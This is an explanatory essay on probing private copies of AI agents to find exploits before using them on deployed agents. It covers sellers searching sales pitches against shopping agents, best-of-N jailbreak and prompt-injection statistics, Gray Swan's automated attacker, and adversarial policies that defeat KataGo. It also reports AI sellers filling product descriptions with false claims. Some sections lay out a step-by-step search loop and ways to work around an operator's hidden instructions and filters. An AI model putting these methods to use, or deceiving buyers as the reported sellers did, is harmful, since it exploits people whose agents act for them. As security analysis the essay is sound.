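# Offline probing of copyable AI agents and how it increases exploitation

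## Copies, probing and three ways an agent loses value

Offline probing means querying copies of an AI agent in private, to rehearse before dealing with the agent itself. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts for someone, for example by shopping, bargaining, trading or playing a game. Because the agent is software, other people can often run copies of it. A copy is any instance that responds to inputs as the deployed agent does, because it runs the same model and ideally has the same instructions and tools.

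For example, a seller wants a shopping agent to buy its $130 headphones. The seller writes a thousand sales pitches and shows each one to a few dozen copies of the agent, alongside a rival's product, noting how often the copies choose the headphones and at what price. Most of the pitches have little effect. The seller sends only the best one to the real agent, which has no sign that the other 999 existed.

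Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a smaller version of this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed language models pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, added one sales sentence to one product in each pair, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is what the sentence is worth to a seller. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the claim that a product was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. The team then scored nine sentences on five pairs of headphones, selected the top scorer and measured it again out of sample. In this controlled two-product test, it was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. Choosing from a thousand sentences should produce a larger gain, though how much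 larger depends on how widely their effects vary.

A seller can gain from even one attempt. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had a seller's AI rewrite a product description once, using data on competitors' sales. The product's market share among AI shoppers rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model.

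Shopping agents already handle real money, though not yet much. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end this year. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders had tailored product information, pricing or offers to decisions made by machines. That figure includes tailoring by any method, so the share who test their wording on copies of agents is presumably lower. Of the consumers surveyed by the identity company Okta, 67% said they were unlikely to let an agent finish a purchase without review.

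### What makes a copy possible

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the weights fixed for each model ID. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison, 2024). A seller who rents the same model through the public interface therefore gets the same weights as the shopping agent's operator.

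Queries are cheap as well. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials for a single academic paper, and each trial asked for a one-word answer.

A copy also starts each new session with no record of the last, so a seller can test a thousand pitches on it without the earlier ones affecting how it responds to the later ones. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai et al., 2026), which had AI buyers choose among competing data tools, opened a new session for every question because deployed agents commonly work that way. Some agents do keep a memory across sessions, which makes a seller's copy less faithful, but that memory doesn't reveal the probing because the probing happened only to the copy.

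Unlike a copyable AI agent, a human buyer who has heard three pitches from the same seller remembers them, grows suspicious or bored, and cannot return to their state of mind before the first. Marketers therefore test pitches on other people, which gives them a population's average reaction, not the particular buyer's. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that game theorists mostly had humans or human-run organisations in mind. Their model lets one player pay to simulate the other first, on the crucial assumption that the simulated AI either does not learn of the simulation or cannot react to it.

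Simulation can also benefit the side being simulated. In one of their examples, a saver will not hand $100,000 to an AI assistant that might steal it. If the saver can spend $7,000 to simulate the assistant, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own) in which the saver is better off by $16,250 on average and the assistant's owner by $25,000. The saver's distrust had prevented a deal, and simulation reduced it enough to make one possible. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, they prove that simulation benefits only the simulator. Haggling over a price is close to zero-sum once both sides want the deal.

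How well a rehearsal pays off depends on transfer, the degree to which an exploit found on a copy also works on the deployed agent. (An exploit is any input, strategy or sequence of offers that makes the agent lose value repeatably.) Transfer can fail in several ways:

- The seller may rent the wrong model. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the "only a few left" line 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet chose it 19% of the time, so a seller who rehearsed on the first and met the second would drive the buyer away.
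- The version may change. Allouah and colleagues found that an update from the preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release shifted market share between products and flipped the model's preference from the bottom row of a page to the top.
- The operator's instructions may be secret. When Buecheler and colleagues reworded the shopping task four ways, the ranking of the customer-count claims held, but the value of the strongest sentences drifted by up to about 8 points.
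- The agent may randomise. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, give the example of a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal odds. Running a copy reveals the odds, which are useless to an opponent, and not the next throw.

### Live and offline attacks

Computer security has dealt with the same asymmetry in password guessing for decades. An attacker can guess live on the login page, where the server can count the attempts, slow them down or lock the account. Or the attacker can steal the server's file of scrambled passwords and test guesses against it on private machines, where the defender can't see them. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) estimates that a password is probably safe from live guessing if it withstands about 10⁶ guesses.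 To be safe from offline guessing, it needs to withstand about 10¹⁴, a hundred million times as many.

The comparison carries over to agents in one important respect. The defender can limit live interactions, meaning those with the deployed agent itself, but not queries to copies. A failed live try can also cost money, end the deal or raise an alarm. *Pushing on String*, a follow-up to the 2014 paper, notes that a legitimate user who has forgotten a password rarely types more than a dozen or so distinct guesses, so a server loses little by blocking further guesses. The operator of a shopping agent could likewise cap the number of offers from any one seller.

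Probing an agent offline differs from cracking passwords offline in other ways, some of which favour the attacker. A password attacker must first steal the password data, and Florencio and colleagues found that offline attacks arise in far fewer circumstances than people generally believe. Someone attacking a shopping agent can buy access to the model behind it. An exploit may also work on every customer whose agent runs the same model in a similar set-up, whereas a cracked password opens only one account, or a few if the owner reuses it.

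On the other hand, a password guess that matches the stolen file will work at the login page until the owner changes the password, whereas a pitch that wins on a copy will only probably win on the agent. There is also always a correct password to find, but a given agent may have no serious weakness. *Pushing on String* argues that extra password strength between the two thresholds is wasted, because guessing is either live or offline with nothing in between. With agents, an attacker can make intermediate gains, since a better copy or a few hundred more queries can turn a 2% premium into a 13% one. The factor of a hundred million for passwords is therefore not an estimate for agents.

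### Three loss channels

An agent can lose value to another party in three ways, and probing need not help an adversary equally with each.

Game-theoretic exploitability is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can win by playing the best response to the agent's fixed policy. If the agent plays policy π, the opponent's expected winnings from strategy σ are u(σ, π), and the value of the game to the opponent is v, then exploitability is the maximum of u(σ, π) over all σ, minus v. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, for $1 a round. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 25 cents. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so the agent's exploitability is 25 cents a round. An opponent needs many rounds at real stakes to learn the agent's habits in live play, but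 can learn them from a copy without risking any money.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent by its own preferences, that together are certain to leave it worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates it with fruit. An agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Holding an apple, it pays a cent to swap for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back. It ends up with the apple it started with and three cents less. The trader doesn't lie and only needs to know the agent's cycle of preferences, which can be learned by questioning a copy of the agent.

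Manipulation means changing what an agent believes, or how it reads its task, so that it acts against its own interests or those of its principal, the person or firm it works for. For example, a seller might claim forty hours of battery life for headphones that last ten. Tang and colleagues tested manipulation with AI sellers of data tools, whose only instruction was to get their tools selected more often and who could rewrite their own descriptions over repeated rounds. Under one of the five seller models, the sellers filled their descriptions with claims that their own evidence contradicted. AI buyers looking for Amazon product data had picked a tool that could answer the question 89% of the time, but this fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. Under the other four models, the buyers kept their success rate. The sellers saw how often each tool had been selected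 in the previous round but had no copies of the buyers to practise on, so the experiment shows how much buyers can lose to manipulation even without probing.

We can tell the channels apart by asking whether the agent would still lose value if it knew the facts, and whether it would still lose value if its preferences were consistent.

| Loss channel | Still loses if it knows the facts? | Still loses if its preferences are consistent? |
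|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic exploitability | Yes | Yes |
| Money pump | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | No | Yes |

"The facts" has to mean facts about the goods, the prices and the task. If the term also covered the opponent's next move, the rock-heavy player would never lose either if it knew the facts.

By this test, losing money because the other side knows one's reservation price is a game-theoretic loss. A buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer will pay, and a seller's is the least the seller will accept. Suppose the shopping agent may spend up to $160 on the headphones. A seller who learns this limit by probing copies of the agent asks for $159 and refuses to go lower. The agent knows exactly what it is buying and its preferences are consistent, but it still pays $29 more than the list price. Unlike rock-paper-scissors, bargaining has no single agreed value, so one has to measure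 the loss against the price the seller would have got without knowing the limit.

Some cases don't fit clearly into one type. GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for an equal pair that "1 out of 10 buyers returns", although the two sentences state the same fact. Consistent preferences would help the agent and more facts would not, which by the test points to the money-pump row. But there is no cycle of trades, only one overpriced purchase caused by the wording. It seems more useful to call this manipulation, since the seller changes how the agent reads the offer. The winning pitch in the opening case could belong to any of these types, or to none. If 10,000 customers really did choose the headphones, the claim is evidence of quality, and Buecheler and colleagues note that a price premium does not by itself prove an irrational bias.

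### Coherence, and two questions

An agent is coherent when its preferences and beliefs fit together well enough for an observer to describe it as maximising expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a value and takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by how likely the action is to produce each outcome. The fruit trader's victim cannot be described this way, because no set of values puts apples above pears, pears above quinces and quinces above apples. Coherence pressure is any process by which losses from incoherence lead the agent, or its successors, to become more coherent. According to AI Impacts, without outside intervention this requires the agent to be able to detect the flaw, face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make the flaw a priority, be motivated by that loss to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Developers who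 can retrain the agent might detect and correct the flaw instead. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Philosophers and AI researchers also dispute whether avoiding exploitation requires expected utility maximisation at all.

Offline probing can make loss more likely. A preference cycle costs an agent nothing if no trader finds it, but a trader who can test copies overnight might find it and take a good deal of money. Amplification is the rise in an agent's expected loss when the adversary can probe first. If an agent overpays an unprepared seller by $2 and a prepared one by $10, the amplification is fivefold as a ratio and $8 as an amount. The ratio can be enormous even when the amount is small, as when a money pump is almost impossible to find live and drains only pennies.

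Which of the three kinds of loss does offline probing amplify most? And do those losses push agents toward coherent preferences, or toward other changes, such as hiding their price limits, randomising their play or checking sellers' claims? The second answer depends a good deal on the first, because even a perfectly coherent shopping agent with a $160 limit still pays $159 to a seller who has learned that limit.

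## How queries to a copy become a working exploit

A seller who probes copies of a shopping agent is running a search, usually with a loop like this:

1. Write a batch of candidate pitches, by hand or with a language model.
2. Show each pitch to several fresh copies of the agent.
3. Score it by how often the copies choose the product, or by how much they will pay.
4. Keep the best few, vary their wording and test the variants.
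5. When the scores stop rising, retest the winner on fresh copies.
6. Use it on the real agent.

Only the last step involves the deployed agent. The seller doesn't need to understand why a pitch works, because they can choose pitches by score. Step 4 helps because variants of a good pitch are more likely to be good than pitches written from scratch. The candidates can also be game strategies, series of trades or whole negotiators. The same loop has produced opponents that beat Go programs stronger than any human.

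### Three kinds of access

A seller who rents the model through its public interface can query the same model the shopping agent uses, but the provider may keep a record of the queries. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic requires anyone who uses Fable to let it retain the data for 30 days. The shopping agent's operator can't see that record, but the provider could, at least in principle, notice an account that asks the same shopping question thirty thousand times.

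Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A seller that runs such a model on its own machines leaves no record with anyone else and can keep the old version after an update. It can also read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. If the model answers without reasoning first, one run is enough to show that a pitch has raised the probability of the answer the seller wants from 50% to 53%. If the seller could see only yes-or-no answers, it would need a thousand runs or more to be reasonably sure of that increase.

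An adversary who can't get the agent's model, or doesn't know which one it uses, can practise on a similar one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an idea of how well attacks developed on one model work on another. The test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Testers developed attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and tried them on newer models in 110 browsing scenarios, ten times each, with the product's protective filters off. The attacks succeeded in 6.04% of tries on Fable 5, 2.64% on Fable 5.1 and 0.28% on Sonnet 5.

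The success rate fell more steeply on Fable 5.1 than the average shows. Some requests trigger a filter that hands the session to an older model. In 11% of tries that model was Opus 4.8, the version after the one the testers had practised on, and those tries produced 20 of the 29 successes. The success rate was therefore about 17% on Opus 4.8 and just under 1% on Fable 5.1 itself, although the sessions that triggered the filter are not a random sample.

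### What repeated tries achieve

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give 99%. An adversary needs about 0.7/p tries for an even chance, or roughly 70 here.

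The formula describes one target, meaning one agent doing one task. Across many targets p varies, which changes how the average failure rate falls. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at maths problems and at jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all problems usually fell much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success chances accounted for most of the failures that remained after many attempts. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception because the testers jailbroke it on every prompt within their limit on attempts, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average.

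Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). The share of targets still unbroken after N tries is then approximately

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part in brackets doesn't change with N, so a sets the pace: ten times as many tries multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−a). The smaller a is, the more targets have a success chance near zero.

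Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success chance of 9.1% per try. If every target had exactly that chance, about one in 14,000 would remain unbroken after a hundred tries each. When the chances vary across targets according to the Beta distribution, 27% remain unbroken after a hundred tries and 11% after a thousand.

The success rate after one try is therefore a poor guide to the rate after a hundred. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method did worse than another on a single try but better by the fifteenth. But from 100 tries per target, their formula predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler estimate.

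### Published attack rates

We can test the independence assumption on agents using prompt injection results. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of these attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the benchmark results for an older Anthropic model at one, ten and a hundred tries, and Anthropic gives results for newer models at one, ten and fifteen. The figures in brackets are the success rates we would expect from each model's one-try rate if every try were independent and equally likely to work.

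| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | Most tries measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63% at 100 (99%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (5.8%) | 6.5% at 15 (8.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% at 15 (5.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (1.0%) | 1.0% at 15 (1.5%) |

For Opus 4.5, assuming that tries are independent gives roughly the right success rate at ten tries but a badly wrong one at a hundred. Either some scenarios are much harder than others, as in the Beta model, or successive tries resemble each other and tend to fail together. We can't determine which from these figures alone. A Beta distribution with a = 0.37 matches the rates at one and a hundred tries but predicts 28% at ten, so it fits better than independence, but not perfectly. For Fable 5.1, the gap between the predicted and measured rates may be only rounding. Attacks succeeded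 in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and that rate predicts the measured 0.7% and 1.0%.

Results by scenario show more directly that vulnerability is uneven. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 tries at each scenario against newer models. On Opus 5, 2.68% of tries succeeded and Shade broke 27 scenarios. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, that success rate would have broken nearly all 40. On Sonnet 5, 0.3% of tries succeeded and Shade broke seven scenarios, compared with about 18 expected under the same assumption.

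The newest models resist known attacks well. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.0% after fifteen tries for Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the best model listed from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, but the assurance refers to the filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests.

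Google's Gemini 4 came out later than the models in that comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), 0.7% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against one version, Argon, and none succeeded against another, Carbon. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that implies OpenAI's model fails in about 2.9% of cases where the instruction sits in outside content. That score comes from OpenAI's own evaluation, so it isn't directly comparable with the Gemini results. OpenAI also describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The later GPT-6.2 models did not improve against every kind of attack. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing regressions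 in jailbreak resistance.

All these rates depend on the set of attacks as well as the model. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported Gray Swan results of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after fifteen tries. By September, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the part of the benchmark it reports, and the figures for the same two models were 4.8% and 6.5%. Carbon's zero also depends on the attacks used, since *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark made by the security vendor PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on Carbon. Rates also vary with the task. VentureBeat reported that all 200 tries against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, whereas on a graphical interface 17.8% of single tries succeeded and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try.

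Testing with a fixed set of attacks also can't show what a new search for attacks would find. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate on Opus 5 rose from 2.68% of tries to 90.93%. On Fable 5.1 the rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, with all of the stronger version's successes coming through the older model that takes over some requests. Filters that inspect incoming content for hidden instructions cut the stronger version's success rate to 18.21% on Opus 5 and 12.80% on Fable 5.1.

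Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios it will face. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and that they risk detection with each attempt. Making those attempts on a copy removes the risk of detection, but not knowing the set-up remains an obstacle to the extent that the copy's instructions and surroundings differ from the real agent's.

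### Luck and the best input

A language model's output is partly random, so the same pitch can succeed on one copy and fail on the next. Suppose every pitch a seller can think of works 5% of the time. After a hundred private tries, the seller has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, but the successful pitch still has only a 5% chance of working on the real agent.

Now suppose that 5% of pitches always work and the rest never do. The chance of at least one success in a hundred private tries is again 99.4%, but this time the pitch that succeeded also works on the real agent. Offline search helps only if some inputs are more likely to succeed than others, because it lets the adversary use the best input instead of an average one. In the first case, all pitches were equally likely to succeed, so searching gave no advantage.

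A curve of success against number of tries can't distinguish a lucky success from an exploit that works reliably. Feng and colleagues, for example, treat each try as a fresh draw of the prompt, the model's response and the verdict on whether it counts as a success. The share of tries that succeed once the search is over is a better measure for an adversary who will get one live attempt. The stronger Shade succeeded in nine out of ten tries on Opus 5, over 40 scenarios with 200 tries each, which is too often to be luck.

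Luck also inflates the score of the winning pitch. If a seller tests 1,000 pitches on 30 copies each, and none of the pitches has any effect, each copy might still have a 50% chance of choosing the seller's headphones. In that case, the top pitch will probably win 23 or 24 of its 30 trials by chance, or nearly 80%.

If the pitches do differ, the top score is part merit and part luck. Let the true success chances vary around 50% with a standard deviation s of 5 percentage points. Thirty trials per pitch add a random error with a standard deviation e of about 9 points. If both follow a bell curve, the top score of a thousand will be about 34 points above average, and the share of that due to merit is

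s² / (s² + e²),

or 23%. The winning pitch therefore scores 84% in the search but really works about 58% of the time. With 1,000 trials per pitch the error shrinks to 1.6 points, and the seller can expect to find a pitch that really works about 65% of the time.

Retesting the winning pitch removes the inflation, because the seller didn't use the new trials to choose it. Buecheler and colleagues remeasured their best sales sentence for this reason. The seller can also save queries by testing every pitch a few times, dropping the weak ones and using the remaining trials on the others.

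### The adversary's budget

Whether a search pays depends on how often the adversary can use the result:

gain = (uses × success chance × value per success) − (queries × price per query).

Where the agent might have bought anyway, the success chance in this formula should be only the increase that the search produced.

Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Help Net Security. (A token is a word or part of one.) At that rate, a shopping question with 1,500 tokens of product text and a 50-token answer would cost $0.0035. If the seller makes $20 on each pair of headphones and runs either of the two searches above, with a final retest of 1,000 trials, the lighter search raises the chance of a sale by 8 percentage points, worth $1.60 for each agent the seller meets, and the heavier search raises it by 15 points, worth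 $3.

| | 30 trials per pitch | 1,000 trials per pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 31,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Cost of queries | $109 | $3,504 |
| Gain if the seller meets 1,000 agents | $1,491 | −$504 |
| Gain if it meets 10,000 agents | $15,891 | $26,496 |

The lighter search pays for itself after 68 agents. The heavier one becomes more profitable than the lighter one only after about 2,400, so a large seller has reason to search more thoroughly than a small one. These costs are for an agent that answers immediately. A query to an agent that browses and reasons at length might cost a hundred times as much. The lighter search would then cost $10,850, and the seller would lose money with 1,000 agents but make about $5,000 with 10,000.

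The seller could instead test its pitches on real customers' agents. Each test of a harmless pitch costs little, since even a mediocre pitch sells headphones half the time. But the lighter search needs 31,000 encounters, so a seller that meets 10,000 agents would run out of customers before finishing it.

With pitches that look suspicious, live failures are dangerous as well. Suppose that each live try works with probability p and that each failure gets the seller cut off with probability d. The chance of succeeding before being cut off is

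p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If one pitch in a hundred works and each failure has a one-in-ten chance of making the operator cut the seller off, the seller has a 9% chance of succeeding before being cut off. On a private copy, the seller could test 500 pitches for $1.75 and have a 99% chance of finding one that works, provided that the pitches that work do so reliably. Even if only half of the pitches that work on the copy also work on the real agent, the seller's first live attempt would succeed about half the time.

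### What breaks transfer

That "half" is the hardest number in the calculation to know beforehand, because the adversary can measure success on the copy as precisely as it likes but can measure how the real agent differs only by interacting with it.

A rented copy may lack the operator's hidden instructions, such as to ignore claims about popularity or to prefer a certain brand. The seller can guess at a dozen versions of the instructions and look for a pitch that does well under all of them. That takes a dozen times the queries, and the winning pitch will usually be weaker under the true instructions than one made for them. The copy may also lack filters that the operator has put around the model. In the browsing test above, the attacks that succeeded in 2.64% of tries on Fable 5.1 never succeeded in 1,100 tries once Anthropic switched on the product's full protections.

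The agent also has information that the seller can't see, such as its user's emails, past purchases and competing offers. A pitch that wins by stressing battery life may lose if the user has asked for light headphones. The seller can vary this context too when rehearsing on the copy, and keep the pitches that work in most of the contexts it tries. Gray Swan built its benchmark in a similar way, selecting 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models.

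The real agent's memory is harder to imitate because the seller has to guess what the agent recorded, such as a late delivery last month. The seller can then write this invented history into the copy's instructions.

Model updates limit how long an exploit lasts, and so how many times the adversary can use it. They don't always make the agent safer, as the regressions in GPT-6.2 show. An adversary with access to the new version can also repeat the search. At $109 per search, the headphone seller could afford to repeat it after every update. Operators can widen the other gaps on purpose, by keeping instructions secret or adding filters, but these measures need to cost the adversary more than another round of queries.

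Even a perfect copy can't show exactly how the real agent will respond, because responses are sampled randomly. A pitch that works 58% of the time is good enough for a seller with 10,000 customers, but it leaves a fraudster with one large target a 42% chance of failure. The uncertainty also grows over a long exchange. If the real agent has a 95% chance of responding as the copy did at each step, a ten-step negotiation will go as rehearsed only about 60% of the time. The adversary then needs a strategy that can handle different replies, and finding one takes more queries than finding a single fixed message.

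## Training an opponent against a fixed game-playing agent

Researchers have taken this kind of search furthest in games, where a program can play a copy of another program millions of times and the rules determine who won. Zero-sum games also allow an exact definition of the loss.

### What a best response can win

Let w(π, σ) be the agent's average winnings when it plays policy π and its opponent plays strategy σ. The value of the game, v\*, is the most the agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does:

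v\* = max over π of [min over σ of w(π, σ)].

The best response is the strategy σ that costs the agent most, so from the agent's side exploitability is

exploitability(π) = v\* − min over σ of w(π, σ).

The rock-heavy player, which throws rock half the time, loses 25 cents a round to an opponent who always plays paper, breaks even against one who always plays rock, and wins 25 cents a round against one who always plays scissors. An opponent who picks at random therefore breaks even, and the paper player's 25-cent gain comes entirely from knowing the agent's habits. A hundred queries to a copy would usually reveal those habits, since about 50 would return rock, compared with about 33 from a player who mixes evenly.

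In rock-paper-scissors, an even mix of the three throws loses nothing on average, even to an opponent who knows the odds. Any minimax policy, meaning one that reaches the maximum in the formula for v\*, is protected in the same way. Its worst-case winnings equal the value of the game, so its exploitability is zero and offline probing cannot reveal a weakness. By practicing against a copy, a poor player can at most learn to stop losing more than the value of the game.

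This immunity covers only two-player zero-sum games, which excludes haggling, because both sides can gain from a deal. A policy that nobody can exploit may also fail to exploit others. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mix only ties, on average, with an opponent who always plays rock. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set a nearly minimax program against a badly flawed one at Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The nearly minimax program won only 30% of what a best response could have won.

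An agent can win more by adapting to weak opponents, but it has to deviate from the minimax policy to do so. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that uses the history of earlier hands to exploit flawed opponents and stays competitive against equilibrium strategies in two small poker games. Equilibrium strategies are an easier test than an opponent trained against the agent, because they don't target the agent's weaknesses.

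In large games, nobody can compute the best response to a fixed agent. The computation is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers therefore train an opponent against the agent and measure how much it wins, which gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

The bound alone can be misleading. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also asking how much training the exploiter needs, which for an agent that others can copy is the effort required to find the exploit.

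### Freezing the victim

To train an adversarial policy, researchers freeze a copy of the agent under attack, known as the victim, so that it stops learning. A new program, the learner, then plays the copy many times. The learner gets a reward when it wins and none when it loses, and after each batch of games an algorithm makes the moves that led to wins more likely. Because the victim's policy no longer changes, it can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a single-player problem that standard methods can handle.

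*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea with simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over, often without any contact.

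Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone didn't explain the adversary's wins. The researchers also hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blind runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time, which showed that the adversary's earlier wins had depended on the runner seeing it.

An exploiter rewarded only for wins has trouble learning if it never wins. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the replica but learned nothing against later ones, probably because it never got a first win. In Go, it learned to win reliably by playing on until the replica passed at the wrong moment and lost on the final count.

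### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but did not use the weights directly, which is roughly the access a paying customer has to a commercial model. Their adversary looked several moves ahead before each move, using the copy of KataGo to predict KataGo's replies. To help the adversary get its first wins, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

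The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the network playing without search (looking ahead). The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

Running the same training against the patched program produced a different and much stronger attack. The new adversary won 1,048 of 1,048 games against the patched network without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games against the original program examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the program is far stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

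These win rates give a measure of exploitability. If the players bet $1 a game and alternate colours, the value of the game is zero by symmetry, and no opponent can win more than $1 a game on average. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games makes about 95 cents a game, so KataGo at that setting was nearly as exploitable as a program can be.

Go players place stones on a grid, and a group of stones dies when the other side fills every empty point next to it. The adversary starts by making a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. A player with a few months' experience might see the danger. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information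 travels around the loop inside the network, causing the network to count the same empty points several times and rate the loop as very safe.

It seems better to count this loss as game-theoretic than as manipulation. The adversary makes no claims, every stone is visible, and the exploitability formula measures exactly what the adversary wins. The case is still close to manipulation, because KataGo loses through a false estimate.

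Training took about a million games. An opponent playing one-hour games around the clock would need 115 years to play that many live. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a partner and analyst, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Training the adversary used about 2,200 days of computing on a V100, an older data-centre chip, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of games against a patched KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

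The trained adversary transferred poorly to other programs because it kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both programs are superhuman, so even these few wins are remarkable for a player of novice strength.

A person could transfer the idea much better. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the trick and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public Go server, a customised KataGo that the team had no part in building. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. He beat Leela Zero too, and other players have since used the trick against several more programs. So an exploit found by a computation-heavy search on one copy can become a method that anyone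 can use against similar agents without querying them first.

### Repairs and new adversaries

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the loop attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network, even when the network played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, using about half as much compute as the first attack, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing loops, but in a slightly different way.

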